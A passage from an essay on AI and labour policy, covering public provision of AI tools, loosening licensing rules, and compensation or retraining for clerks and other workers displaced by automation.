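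Public money can therefore overcome a lack of equipment quickly, but it doesn't guarantee a good tool. Doctors now use AI scribes to spend less time on those same records. The government can also widen access as an employer. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of American patent examiners had used the AI search features their office provided, a far higher rate than in most workplaces. An accounting clerk at a small private firm would need something else, such as a subsidised subscription or access through a library or college.

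Workers sometimes lack legal permission to make full use of an AI tool, as when a nurse has an excellent diagnostic tool but only doctors may diagnose. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest loosening such licensing rules, which costs the state little but exposes existing professionals to competition. Gans remarks that doctors wouldn't call the change pro-worker.

### Support for people who leave the occupation

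Some clerks won't become advisers, whatever tools they get. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) lists proposals for people in this position, including a basic income, a share in capital, guaranteed jobs and retraining funds. These measures spread the gains that the clerk's old employer keeps, so they address premise 5 whether or not premise 4 holds.

The money could come from the tax in *The AI Layoff Trap*. The paper favours giving the revenue to displaced workers, through payments at first and retraining for the longer term. The money could also come from workers who gain from AI. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages fall for people who compete with AI and rise faster than the economy grows for those who complement it. The paper works out which taxes would leave every group of workers better off.

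People at risk of automation tend to support compensation but not necessarily investment in skills, according to research cited in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work. This is understandable, because changing occupation is expensive and a 58-year-old clerk may retire before recouping the cost. Brynjolfsson's worry applies most to cash payments, since people who depend on them can't threaten to withdraw their labour.

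The definition of a displaced worker matters as much as the amount each one receives. If AI mainly slows hiring, a fund for workers who lose their jobs would help dismissed clerks but not school-leavers who would once have been hired to enter invoices.
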